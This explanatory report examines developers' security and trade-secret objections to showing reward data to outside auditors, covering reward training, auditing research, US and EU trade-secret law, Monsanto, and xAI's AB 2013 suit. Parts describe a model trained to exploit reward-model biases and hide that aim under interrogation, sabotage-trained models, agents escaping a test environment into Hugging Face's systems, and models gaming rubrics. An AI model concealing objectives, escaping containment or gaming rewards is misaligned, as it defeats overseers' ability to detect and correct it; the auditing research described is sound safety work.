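# Security and trade-secret objections to showing reward data to outside auditors

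## What reward data is, why auditors want it and why developers refuse

Reward data is the material that determines which answers earn a language model a high score during training. It consists of reward models, grader prompts, rubrics and preference datasets. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant with particular manners, habits and limits, and they seldom show it to outsiders. Auditors want to see it because a fault in what training rewards tends to become a fault in the model. Developers reply that access would endanger their security and trade secrets (roughly, information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect).

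### How training by reward works

Suppose a user writes, "I want to put all my savings into my cousin's restaurant. Good idea?" The model produces two answers. In answer A, it praises the user's courage and wishes the cousin luck. In answer B, it warns against putting everything into one business and asks whether the user has seen the restaurant's accounts. A paid rater reads both and records that A is better. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one row of a preference dataset.

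Raters cannot judge every answer that a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the verdicts is the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

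The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model starts by giving A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is −0.3, and the formula gives a 43% chance that the rater prefers A. The rater actually preferred A, so the training procedure adjusts the reward model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make that verdict more probable. It does this by lowering a penalty, −ln P, which here is 0.85. After many such rows, the scores might be 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The difference is then 1.2, the probability 77% and the penalty 0.26. Adding ten to every score would not change any of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

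The developer then uses the reward model to train the policy, which is the model the developer wants to improve. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers that score above average more probable and those that score below average less probable. With scores of 1.6 and 0.4, the average is 1.0, so the algorithm weights the admiring answer by +0.6 and the warning by −0.6. The algorithm usually also subtracts a penalty when the policy moves far from its starting point, because a policy trained only to maximize the score will learn to produce text that the reward model overrates.

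When raters who like encouragement judge responses to many thousands of prompts, the assistant trained on their ratings learns to flatter, even if nobody wrote an instruction to flatter the user. The preference exists only as a pattern in the labels, which is the kind of thing an auditor would hope to find.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the preference dataset may be the only reward data. Developers can also replace human raters with a language model. They then need a grader prompt, which is the scoring model's written instructions, and often a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria with weights.

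### Four kinds of material

The four kinds of reward data differ considerably in size and in what a reader could learn from them. The sizes below are illustrative calculations, not figures from any one company.

| Kind | Form | Size | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | Prompts, each with two or more answers and a verdict | 100,000 records of 4 kilobytes each come to 400 megabytes | Single judgements, including biases that nobody intended |
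| Reward model | A neural network | 70 billion weights of two bytes each come to 140 gigabytes | A score for any answer, without reasons |
| Grader prompt | Instructions in ordinary language | A few pages | What the developer meant to reward |
| Rubric | Criteria, often weighted | A few lines for one task, though a developer may hold thousands | What counts in a given task, and for how much |

A person could read a grader prompt in ten minutes and remember the gist, but nobody could memorize 140 gigabytes of reward model weights. The two materials therefore pose different leak risks, and an auditor learns different things from each. An auditor needs both to see whether the reward model does what the developer intended. For example, an auditor who suspects flattery might find that the grader prompt explicitly forbids it, then run the reward model on frank and flattering versions of one answer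 and find that it still rewards flattery.

### Who the auditors are

An outside auditor is a person or body independent of the developer that checks the developer's claims about a model or its training. Some are government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Neither is guaranteed access or political independence. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office has had CAISSI officials report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

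Other auditors are non-profit evaluators or commissioned firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law of July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries.

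Developers can tightly limit outside access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report.

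### What access adds to testing from outside

Black-box access, the most limited kind, lets an auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made what is now the standard case that auditors need more. They distinguished black-box access from grey-box access, which exposes some of a model's inner workings, and white-box access, which exposes all of them and allows the auditor to retrain the model. They also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for access to material around a model, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

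Reward data belongs under that last heading. Even full white-box access to a policy would not include it, because the reward model is a separate network and the policy's weights contain no readable copy of the labels.

They argue that no test can cover all the possible inputs, so an auditor must guess where to look. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Information about training improves the auditor's guesses. For instance, if a developer drew its raters from a narrow group of people, that suggests particular biases to test for. Training data also lets an auditor trace a fault to its source. In the restaurant example, a black-box tester might try a hundred prompts, none of them about money and family, and find nothing wrong. Someone with the preference dataset could count how often raters chose admiration over advice.

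When Casper and colleagues wrote, publicly known voluntary external audits had been mostly black-box. Developers had argued for keeping them that way. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more moderate. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, notes that such access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

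Goyal and colleagues tested how access affects auditing by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries helped auditors estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, but seeing inside the classifier hardly did. In detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another, auditors that saw only the classifier's prediction did no better than chance, regardless of their size or number of queries. For detecting lies told by large language models, the benefit of seeing inside the model fell between these two cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer. But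 even with all the data and access on offer, their average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on.

So the value of access depends on the question, and Google's "always" was too strong. But these experiments varied access to a model's internals, and none tested access to reward data. The closest evidence on reward data is an auditing game.

### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues described an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models by writing whatever it had learned that reward models overrate, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model.

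*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained in stages. It first read synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a bias toward film recommendations and needless decimal places. Further training, partly on example answers and partly by reinforcement, then taught it to act on those biases and to hide the objective. The experimenters left a few biases out of this later training to check whether the model had learned the general aim or only a set of specific behaviors.

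The outcome fits the auditors' case. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team limited to querying the model did not.

The replication shows in more detail why outside testing can fail. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They scored each answer by how many of the applicable biases it showed, paired the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the two lowest, and trained on the pairs by DPO. In a last round they trained the model to resist interrogation. Before that round, an automated interrogator could get the model to talk about its objective. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also failed, as did having it continue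 a third-person text about "the assistant". In the original game, these two techniques had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

An auditor with the preference pairs would have had a much easier time, because the winning answers are full of film recommendations and stray decimals and the losing ones are not. The auditor could have seen this pattern in the data without having to get the model to reveal it.

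Still, this was a planted case, and it overstates the value of access in several ways. The winning side in the original game had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed, let alone the reward data within it. The training data also included documents that described the biases explicitly. A real preference dataset has no such description, and a real fault may be a slight bias spread over a hundred thousand rows. One game with four teams can't give a reliable success rate. And because the experimenters planted the objective, the game doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

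In other planted cases, however, auditors have identified sabotage from behaviour alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated testing agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. But the three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and the automated agent flagged only one of them on its own.

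More evidence does not always make an audit better. Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, showed that tools which find accurate evidence often fail to improve the verdicts of the AI agents using them. An agent may neglect the tool or not know how to interpret its findings. A human auditor given a million preference labels could have the same trouble.

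The evidence makes it likely that reward data would help most when a model hides something or its faults are rare. None of these experiments measured how much it would help with a commercial model.

### The objection

The worries developers have stated are mostly about training and research information in general. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A British parliamentary committee asked for the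 basis of the redactions, and White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and that the committee could not have it.

These are reasons against publication, which is different from giving auditors access. Anthropic presents deep access for evaluators as its answer to being unable to publish. Sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One source added that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Reward data is a clear example of that overlap. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), OpenAI says it does not want to approve whole reports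 but usually removes secret details.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for deep access to non-public information, but accepts that such access could expose valuable intellectual property to leaks, theft or sabotage.

Applied to reward data, the objection comes to an argument with five premises:

1. Reward data is a valuable secret.
2. Its leak would let a rival train a model with similar behaviour (replication) or train one on the reward model's scores (distillation), or would help people to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to do what its training or safeguards are meant to prevent.
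3. An auditor's access adds substantially to the chance of a leak.
4. No safeguard, whether a supervised reading room, a secure enclave, vetting or a legal duty of confidentiality, reduces that added chance enough.
5. The expected loss that remains exceeds what the audit gains.

If all five hold, a developer is better off refusing. Let q be the amount by which the auditor raises the chance of a leak, s the share of that added risk that remains after safeguards, L the loss if a leak happens, and G the gain from the audit. The objection holds only if s × q × L is greater than G. With invented figures of a $2 billion loss, an added risk of 1 percentage point, and safeguards that remove four fifths of that risk, the expected loss is $4 million.

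The argument depends on details that the developers' statements leave vague. The loss L should include only harm that rivals and attackers could not do without the leak. The risk q should likewise exclude the danger that employees and hackers pose even without an audit. Both will differ between a three-page grader prompt and a 140-gigabyte reward model, so the argument might succeed for one and fail for the other.

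Premise 4 also depends on premise 5, because nobody can judge whether a safeguard reduces the risk "enough" without saying how much the audit is worth and to whom. The developer bears the loss if a rival copies a model's behaviour, but the public bears some of the loss if a leak makes jailbreaks easier, and the public is also the main beneficiary of a good audit. A company that counts only its own losses and benefits may therefore find premise 5 true when a regulator, using the same figures, finds it false. White concedes that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this "a trade-off", but does not quantify either side of it in the letter.

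## Whether reward data is a trade secret, and whether an audit would end its protection

The objection assumes that reward data is a valuable secret. American and European law both define a trade secret, and much reward data meets the definition, though some plainly does not. Showing the data to an auditor who has agreed to keep it secret does not normally end its legal protection.

### The legal test

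In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Title 18, section 1839(3) of the United States Code defines a trade secret as nearly any kind of business, scientific or technical information, including compilations, methods and program code, that meets certain conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, divides these conditions into three elements.

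The European Union had no common definition of a trade secret until 2016 (Dubey, *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, 2026). Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) supplied one, also with three elements.

| Element | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, "as a body" or in its exact arrangement |
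| Value | It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret | It has commercial value because it is secret |
| Effort | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret |

Under both definitions, information can be a trade secret even if a thousand employees know it, as long as the trade at large does not. Its value must also come from being secret, so being expensive to produce is not enough.

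Both laws also allow rivals to discover a secret through their own work. According to an overview by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Article 3 of the Directive makes it lawful to discover a secret independently, or to learn it by studying or testing a product on the market. American law likewise permits reverse engineering. Trade-secret law therefore protects the developer's files much better than what a customer could infer by studying the assistant's answers.

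### Four items under the test

A reward model's weights are the easiest part for the developer to claim as a trade secret. Nobody can read them off the finished assistant, and a rival who had them could skip collecting labels and training a reward model. The claim is weaker if the developer only lightly adjusted a model that someone else had published. It also weakens with age, because a reward model built for a retired assistant may be worth little, although American law also counts potential value.

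A preference dataset can qualify as a trade secret even when its individual rows are unremarkable. A rival would learn nothing from one verdict on one answer about a cousin's restaurant, but it might learn a good deal from a hundred thousand verdicts, and both definitions protect collections. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by Elon Musk's AI company, cites a California decision that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. If 60,000 rows of a dataset came from a public collection and 40,000 from the developer's own raters, the developer could not make the public rows secret by guarding its copy. It could claim the other 40,000, and perhaps the way it selected and mixed the whole dataset.

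If a labelling contractor's raters never promised confidentiality, an opponent could argue that the developer had not taken the reasonable measures that trade-secret law requires to keep the reward data secret.

The trade-secret claim is much weaker for a grader prompt that paraphrases a published policy. Suppose the developer publishes a rule against flattery and uses a grader prompt that instructs the scoring model to mark flattery down. Rewording a public rule does not make it secret. The developer could still claim whatever the public version leaves out, such as an instruction to deduct two points out of ten for an unearned compliment, or an exception for certain customers. An auditor could then read most of the prompt without learning any secret. But the auditor most needs the unpublished lines, because they show where the company's training departs from its stated policy.

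A generic rubric that awards points for accuracy, relevance and clear writing fails the test for a trade secret. Any teacher could have written it, and a rival would gain nothing by stealing it. A developer with ten thousand task-specific rubrics, and weights it adjusted over months of trials, has a far stronger claim to trade-secret protection for the collection and the weights.

Even a strong trade-secret claim doesn't show that a leak would cause the large loss on which the objection depends. The law requires only that a secret have some value, so a court could find that a preference dataset is a trade secret without finding that L, the loss from a leak, is anywhere near $2 billion.

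### Who receives the data

Objections to access often do not distinguish between publication, submission to a regulator, and disclosure to a named person who has agreed to secrecy, although these have different legal effects.

Publication ends protection, because the information becomes generally known. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that owners lose their property right in a secret if they disclose it publicly or to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement has that obligation, so the second condition would not apply.

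Disclosure to that auditor is consistent with every element of the definition. The information is still not generally known in the trade, its value to rivals is unchanged, and the agreement is itself one of the reasonable measures. Developers already rely on the principle that sharing a secret with someone who has promised to keep it does not end protection, since they share datasets with their own engineers. To show that it guards its datasets, xAI told the court that its employees sign confidentiality provisions, can open only the datasets their jobs require, and lose access when a project no longer needs it.

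The company also cited protective orders, including one in a lawsuit against OpenAI, as evidence that courts regard training data as secret. A protective order restricts what the other side in a lawsuit may do with material it receives. Such an order would have little point if showing the material to opposing lawyers ended its secrecy.

Confidential disclosure can still go wrong if it is unclear what is confidential. If an agreement covers "confidential materials" without listing them, and an engineer explains the reward model's weights to the auditor over lunch, the two sides may later disagree about whether the agreement covered the conversation. Marking every page "secret", including the public policy, also makes it impossible for the auditor to tell which lines need care.

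Onward sharing is more serious. The auditor may pass a rubric to a statistician who has not signed a confidentiality agreement, or quote it in a draft report that goes to a funder. Under American law, later recipients are generally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the secret reached them improperly, so the secret's owner may find it hard to stop other recipients from using or sharing it.

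Giving reward data to a government auditor adds the risk that someone will obtain it through a public-records request. The American Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, but an official has to recognize the material as a trade secret, and the requester can contest that decision in court. A private evaluator under contract to the developer does not ordinarily face such requests. Whether data given to a government stays protected depends first on what the government promised when it received the data.

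### Monsanto and the pesticide data

*Monsanto* concerned the test data that pesticide makers must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register their products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. The law, as Congress amended it in 1978, let the EPA use one company's data when judging a later applicant's product, and disclose much of the data even if that revealed trade secrets. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The trial court agreed, said that the scheme gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense", and barred the EPA from applying it.

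The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property and that the government can therefore "take" them. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over each batch of data.

| Date of submission | What the law provided at the time | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise about how the EPA would use or disclose the data | No taking |
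| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The company could mark data as trade secrets, and the law guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use | Use or disclosure against that guarantee could be a taking, unless compensation covered the loss |
| After September 30, 1978 | The law set out in advance how the EPA could use and disclose the data | No taking |

For the earliest period, Monsanto cited the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose secrets without authority. The Court replied that the Act punishes unauthorized disclosure and does not guarantee that Congress will never authorize disclosure. In a partial dissent reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, Justice O'Connor objected that the majority had concluded too quickly from "some evidence" of a widespread agency practice that Monsanto could not have expected exclusive use.

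The Court also set aside the trial court's order blocking the EPA from applying the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation if there had been a taking.

The middle period shows that an express promise and a right to mark data can protect a company, but also that vague rules on marking can keep important data from the public. Congress had not defined which data companies could mark. The EPA thought the category covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies sued and won rulings that it could include health and safety data. As a result, the EPA could not disclose much of the data on which it had based its pesticide registrations.

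Congress responded in 1978 by letting qualified requesters obtain health, safety and environmental data. Information that would reveal manufacturing or quality-control processes stayed confidential unless the head of the EPA found disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Employees and contractors who wrongfully disclosed secrets faced criminal penalties.

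Audit results resemble the safety data, while a reward model looks more like a manufacturing process, which Congress mostly kept from the public. *Monsanto* therefore offers little support for publishing reward data. It offers more support for a law that gives developers advance notice that they must show reward data to an auditor, on stated terms, if they want to sell future models. A law that exposed data a company had already submitted under a promise of secrecy would be much easier to challenge.

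The case also involved a harm that can occur without a leak. Monsanto objected to the EPA's use of its data for a rival's benefit, even inside the agency. An auditor who works for two developers could cause similar harm by recommending to one a scoring method learned from the other, so a confidentiality agreement should restrict use as well as disclosure.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The most direct recent test of trade-secret claims over AI training data concerns publication, not auditing. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the datasets' sources, the number of data points (which can be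 given as a range), any cleaning or processing, and any use of synthetic data.

AB 2013's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so the law probably covers preference datasets, but developers only have to summarize them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that developers need not publish model weights or source code. None of the twelve topics the summary must cover requires developers to disclose the text of a grader prompt.

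xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and published a limited summary the next day that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. A rival that knew the sources, it argued, would immediately acquire whatever it lacked.

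The company based two Fifth Amendment arguments on this. The first was that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so forced publication is itself a taking. The second, made in the alternative, relied on the kind of expectations at issue in *Monsanto*. xAI had begun investing in its datasets in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, but the law covered models released since 2022 and offered no compensation or way to mark anything confidential. xAI also argued that the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and was too vague to follow.

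On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. On the takings claim, he accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but he found xAI's pleading too general and abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

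On free speech, the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states have more room to regulate. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but did not find it likely enough for an injunction. He also found too little in the record to support the vagueness claim.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California answered that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of the law, in which the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, urged the court to apply a relaxed standard of review. On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California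 force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains enforceable in the meantime.

The ruling suggests that a developer cannot rely on a general statement that its reward data is secret. The developer would have to say which rubrics or labels differ from common practice, and why a rival would want them. But this is one judge's preliminary decision, and xAI may still supply the missing details. The ruling does not establish that training data falls outside trade-secret law.

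xAI's competitors have also made its position harder. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries without suing. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance must reveal anything valuable. Sokhansanj also contrasts AB 2013 with SB 53, another Californian law on AI, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

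A confidential audit would avoid xAI's main complaints because the data would not go to competitors and the developer could mark what is secret. xAI argued that reports from "outside certifiers" would be far more useful to consumers than raw data about training. It meant certifiers who test how well a model performs, not ones who read its reward data, but its lawyers would still find it awkward to argue that any outside scrutiny destroys a trade secret.

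### What a court cannot restore

A developer can accept all of this and still refuse access. Its best argument is that legal protection matters mainly after a leak, when it may be worth little. If an auditor's copy of a preference dataset appears on a public website, a judge can order the site to remove it and the auditor to pay damages, but cannot undo what rivals have already learned. xAI quotes the *Monsanto* opinion for the point that a secret's value lies in the competitive advantage of exclusive access, which disclosure destroys. Damages may not make up for the loss either, because a small non-profit evaluator could not pay $2 billion.

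The reply is stronger if the rival is abroad. The American statute covers some conduct in other countries, for instance when the offender is American or part of the offence took place in the United States. But a foreign company with no assets or customers in the United States could ignore a judgment. To win a judgment, the developer would have to prove the theft, which would be difficult if the only evidence were that the rival's assistant had begun to behave like its own. Congress acted on a similar worry in 1978, when it barred the EPA from giving pesticide data to foreign or multinational producers without the original company's consent.

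The reply is right about remedies, but it concerns how likely and how damaging a leak would be, not the legal effect of an audit. The same risk arises with every engineer and labelling contractor who already handles the data. Developers accept it because they need the work done, and they manage it by limiting what each person can see. The risk of a leak is a good reason to limit what an auditor can copy, but a poor reason to withhold a generic rubric or the lines of a grader prompt that merely restate a public policy, because those contain no secret.

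## Whether a rival could rebuild a model's behaviour from leaked reward data

A rival with leaked reward data would still need other things to copy the developer's assistant, including a base model (a network that has already learned from a huge body of text), prompts to train it on, computing power, and engineers who can run reinforcement learning at scale. Base models are easy to find because companies such as Alibaba publish theirs for anyone to download. Computing power is expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025.

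Leaked reward data helps a rival to the extent that it replaces work the rival would still have to do. The available experiments used public or purpose-made reward data, not a company's leaked files, so they are only indirect evidence of what a rival could do with a leak.

### What developers pay for it

The case for secrecy starts with how much companies spend on this data. Reinforcement learning is now central to how the leading companies train their models. It uses environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result, and Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. *Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate, from investors and industry insiders, that AI companies spent more than $10 billion in 2025 on training data that experts make to order. About five companies accounted for most of that.

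Contractors' revenues also indicate how much AI developers spend on training data. SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, above $1.4 billion. A newer contractor, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models. The Mercor figures come from a financial document reported by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the doctors, lawyers and other specialists who do the work. At the upper end, recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

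These sums also cover example answers, tests and simulated software, and none is for reward data alone. But they make it hard to argue that the material is cheap.

A rival also cannot get equivalent rubrics by asking a chatbot to write them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) calls expert-written rubrics the gold standard and notes that a single dataset can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. It presents a method for getting language models to write rubrics, and compares how those rubrics and the experts' rank the same answers. On four benchmarks the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that language models capture some of the general intent of human-written rubrics but miss their finer structure.

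Gaps in a rubric matter because models exploit them during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers falls. A rubric is therefore valuable if its developer has spent months finding and closing such gaps, and because it is plain text, a thief could use it with any base model.

### A leaked reward model

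A leaked reward model would let a rival score answers at once, without hiring any raters. But a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. If the raters in the restaurant example liked one warm sentence at the start of an answer, the reward model learns that warmth earns points. Its training data included no answers with ten compliments in a row, so its score for one is an extrapolation and may be very high. Training then pushes the policy toward such answers. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

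Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, optimized a policy against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves:

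Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the optimized policy's answers differ from the starting policy's. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constant α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors reduce that benefit.

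With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling works best at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is 1.0. This means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75.

More data made the proxies better and harder to exploit, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they were barely better than chance. Later studies found the same rise and decline with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that, like DPO, use no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for rubric rewards when the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

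The developer can manage this problem by asking raters whether the latest answers are better, and stopping training or updating the reward model if they are not. A rival with only the leaked file would see the score rise, but would have to pay its own raters to find out where true quality peaked.

The leaked file may also work poorly with the rival's policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI trained one policy against 17 reward models. Decent reward models built from the same starting model as the policy all improved it to a similar level. Those built from a different starting model often failed to improve it, even when they had excellent benchmark scores. The researchers advise others to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than reuse its weights.

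A patient rival could get round the mismatch by having the leaked model label pairs of answers written by the rival's own policy, then training a new reward model, with the right ancestry, on those labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did something close to this for research in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-weight reward model from the Llama family to label the training data for small reward models from the Qwen family. So a leaked reward model would save the rival some labelling, but not the rest of the work.

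A better reason to guard the weights is that a stolen reward model may contain most of a language model. Developers commonly make a reward model by taking one of their own language models and adding an output that produces a single number, as Gao and his co-authors did with GPT-3 models. A rival that stole the 140 gigabytes of reward model could probably train it to write text again, which would supply part of the base model the rival was missing.

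### A leaked preference dataset

A preference dataset is easier to reuse, because the rival can train its own reward model on it or apply DPO directly. The dataset's value depends on how much it adds to the data anyone can already download.

A lot of preference data is already public. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released over 40,000 human-labelled samples from the chipmaker NVIDIA, covering science, programming and several languages, under a licence that allows commercial use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 million preference pairs collected from public sources. People verified a small part by hand, language models and reward models filtered the rest, and 26 million pairs remained. A reward model with 8 billion weights, trained on those pairs, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for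 Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they judged the same answers. Even the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion weights, averaged 70.9.

Those two competitors date from 2024, and the comparison does not include the private reward models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Benchmark scores are also an uncertain guide to training. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warned that a reward model with a higher score did not necessarily produce a better policy.

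Results for trained policies are more direct evidence. The Allen Institute publishes the preference data for its Tülu 3 models. Malik and colleagues report that DPO on this data raised the 8-billion-parameter version's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.3. Their best run with a separate reward model did slightly better. Liu and colleagues list data from the institute's OLMo project among the earlier public collections.

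How much would a stolen dataset add? Aouad and colleagues found that the gain from reward training grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. If it holds beyond that range, a rival that already had 100,000 comparisons and stole another 900,000 would multiply its gain by √(log 1,000,000 / log 100,000), which is about 1.10. Ten times the data would buy a tenth more improvement, and only if the rival also raised K.

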